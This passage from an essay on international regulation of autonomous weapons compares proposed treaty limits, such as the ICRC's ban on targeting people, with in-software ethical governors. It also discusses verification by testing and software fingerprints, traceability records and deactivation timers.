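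The other addition would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but it had been removed by July. Under the laws of war, a civilian object can become a lawful target because of how an army uses it. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. Unlike a tank, which is military whatever it is being used for, the bus may no longer be a lawful target by the time a weapon sent to attack it arrives.

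Applied to weapons that already exist or that engineers could build, the two versions would probably work out as follows.

| Weapon | July draft | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx firing at missiles | Allowed with controls | Allowed with controls |
| Drone that hunts mobile missile launchers | Allowed with limits on time and area | The same |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Allowed if its effects are predictable enough | Banned |
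| Drone that picks fuel tanks at petrol stations | Lawful only if the tank is a military objective at that moment | Banned, because a petrol station isn't military by nature |
| Weapon that adds its own targets as it learns | Breaks the rule that only people change targets | The same |

The ban on targeting people would do the most to change what armies may build. It would also be practical, because a machine that may never aim at a person doesn't have to decide whether that person is a civilian, a fighter or someone trying to surrender. But a drone aimed at an army truck could still kill a driver who has climbed out and is waving a white shirt. An army under attack by infantry may also ask why it can use an autonomous weapon against a tank with four people inside but not against four people on foot. The ICRC can answer that tanks are easier to recognise and that civilians rarely drive them.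 Because that answer rests on the risk of mistakes, it would become weaker if machines got much better at telling people apart, while an objection based on respect for the people killed would not.

### What each remedy assumes about machines

Arkin's ethical governor and the two-part treaty are both meant to prevent unlawful attacks. The governor works only if the machine can recognise what matters, such as a hospital or a surrender. The treaty relies less on the machine's perception, because a commander can keep a drone away from a town even if the drone can't recognise one. But the commander must then predict what the drone will meet, and a refugee convoy may enter an empty area ten minutes after launch.

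A government that wants to kill civilians can change or delete the moral rules in its robots' software, and it can also refuse to join a treaty or break one. Breaking a treaty gives other states a legal ground for complaint and perhaps sanctions, but disabling the software breaks no international rule unless a treaty requires that software.

If self-aware weapons ever exist, some physical limits on their use will hold better than rules in code. For example, a drone with fuel for 40 minutes can't fly for three hours, even if it is self-aware.

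### Verifying a limit made of software

A treaty works better if states can check each other's compliance, which is unusually difficult with autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but as Wallach conceded, a permitted weapon and a forbidden one may differ by only a few lines of code. The Convention has no inspectorate to check for such differences. Türkiye also put on record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data, and other manufacturing countries probably agree.

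Without the code, inspectors could still test the weapon, but they would need many trials. Suppose a drone's rule against attacking people fails in 1 percent of encounters. The chance of seeing no failure in 100 independent trials is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. It takes about 300 trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent, and inspectors would need a fresh set for each important change in conditions, such as fog, darkness or snow. Even a perfect result would apply only to the version they tested.

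A cryptographic fingerprint could help with that last problem. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a program, and in practice any change to the program produces a different string. A state could register the fingerprint of the tested version, and inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprint of the software in weapons they picked at random. They wouldn't need to read the code, which might satisfy Türkiye. But they would need access to the weapons and some assurance that the weapon's computer was reporting its software accurately. The owner could also load different software the next day. Fingerprints would therefore be most useful between states that already allow inspections, but the states most worried about each other usually don't allow them.

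Hardware is easier to check than software. Anyone who opens a drone can see whether it has a receiver, and without one nobody can call the drone back. But finding a receiver doesn't prove that the software obeys the commands it receives.

The chair's reading of the definition simplifies one part of verification. If a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, inspectors needn't prove which mode its crew used. How the reading applies to DevDroid's machine gun is less clear, because the company says it could enable automatic firing with an update. A lawyer could argue either that the gun already has this capability or that it will have it only after the update.

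States will probably learn most after an attack. The July draft's traceability requirement would help, since a record of what the weapon detected and why it fired could show whether a person had set its limits and whether it stayed within them. But the weapon's owner would hold that record and might not hand it over. Ukrainian experts could examine the Molniya's target list only because its makers had left the computer unencrypted, and they can easily encrypt it in the next model.

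### Combining the two

The measures in the July draft already combine the two remedies. Engineers have to build a lock into the weapon to guarantee that only a person can change its targets, and limits on time and area are much more dependable if the weapon disarms itself when it reaches them. These are moral constraints in the broad sense, and they require the machine to recognise only its position, the time and who is giving it orders.

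Deactivation is harder, because armies gave drones autonomy partly so they could keep operating when jammed, and jamming also blocks an order to stop. Negotiators could require a working link for dangerous missions, or accept a timer that disarms the weapon if it receives no signal for several minutes. The timer would limit how long a mistake could continue, but a commander still couldn't save a family who walked into view before it ran out.

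States could add more ambitious constraints to weapons that the treaty allows. A drone that may attack only launchers could also carry software that makes it turn away from a red cross or a crowd, as Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed for ordinary missiles. If the software misses the red cross, the limits on targets and area still apply. Negotiators should be much more reluctant to let a state field a prohibited weapon because it has a good governor, since other states would have to rely on that state's account of what the governor does and whether it is switched on.
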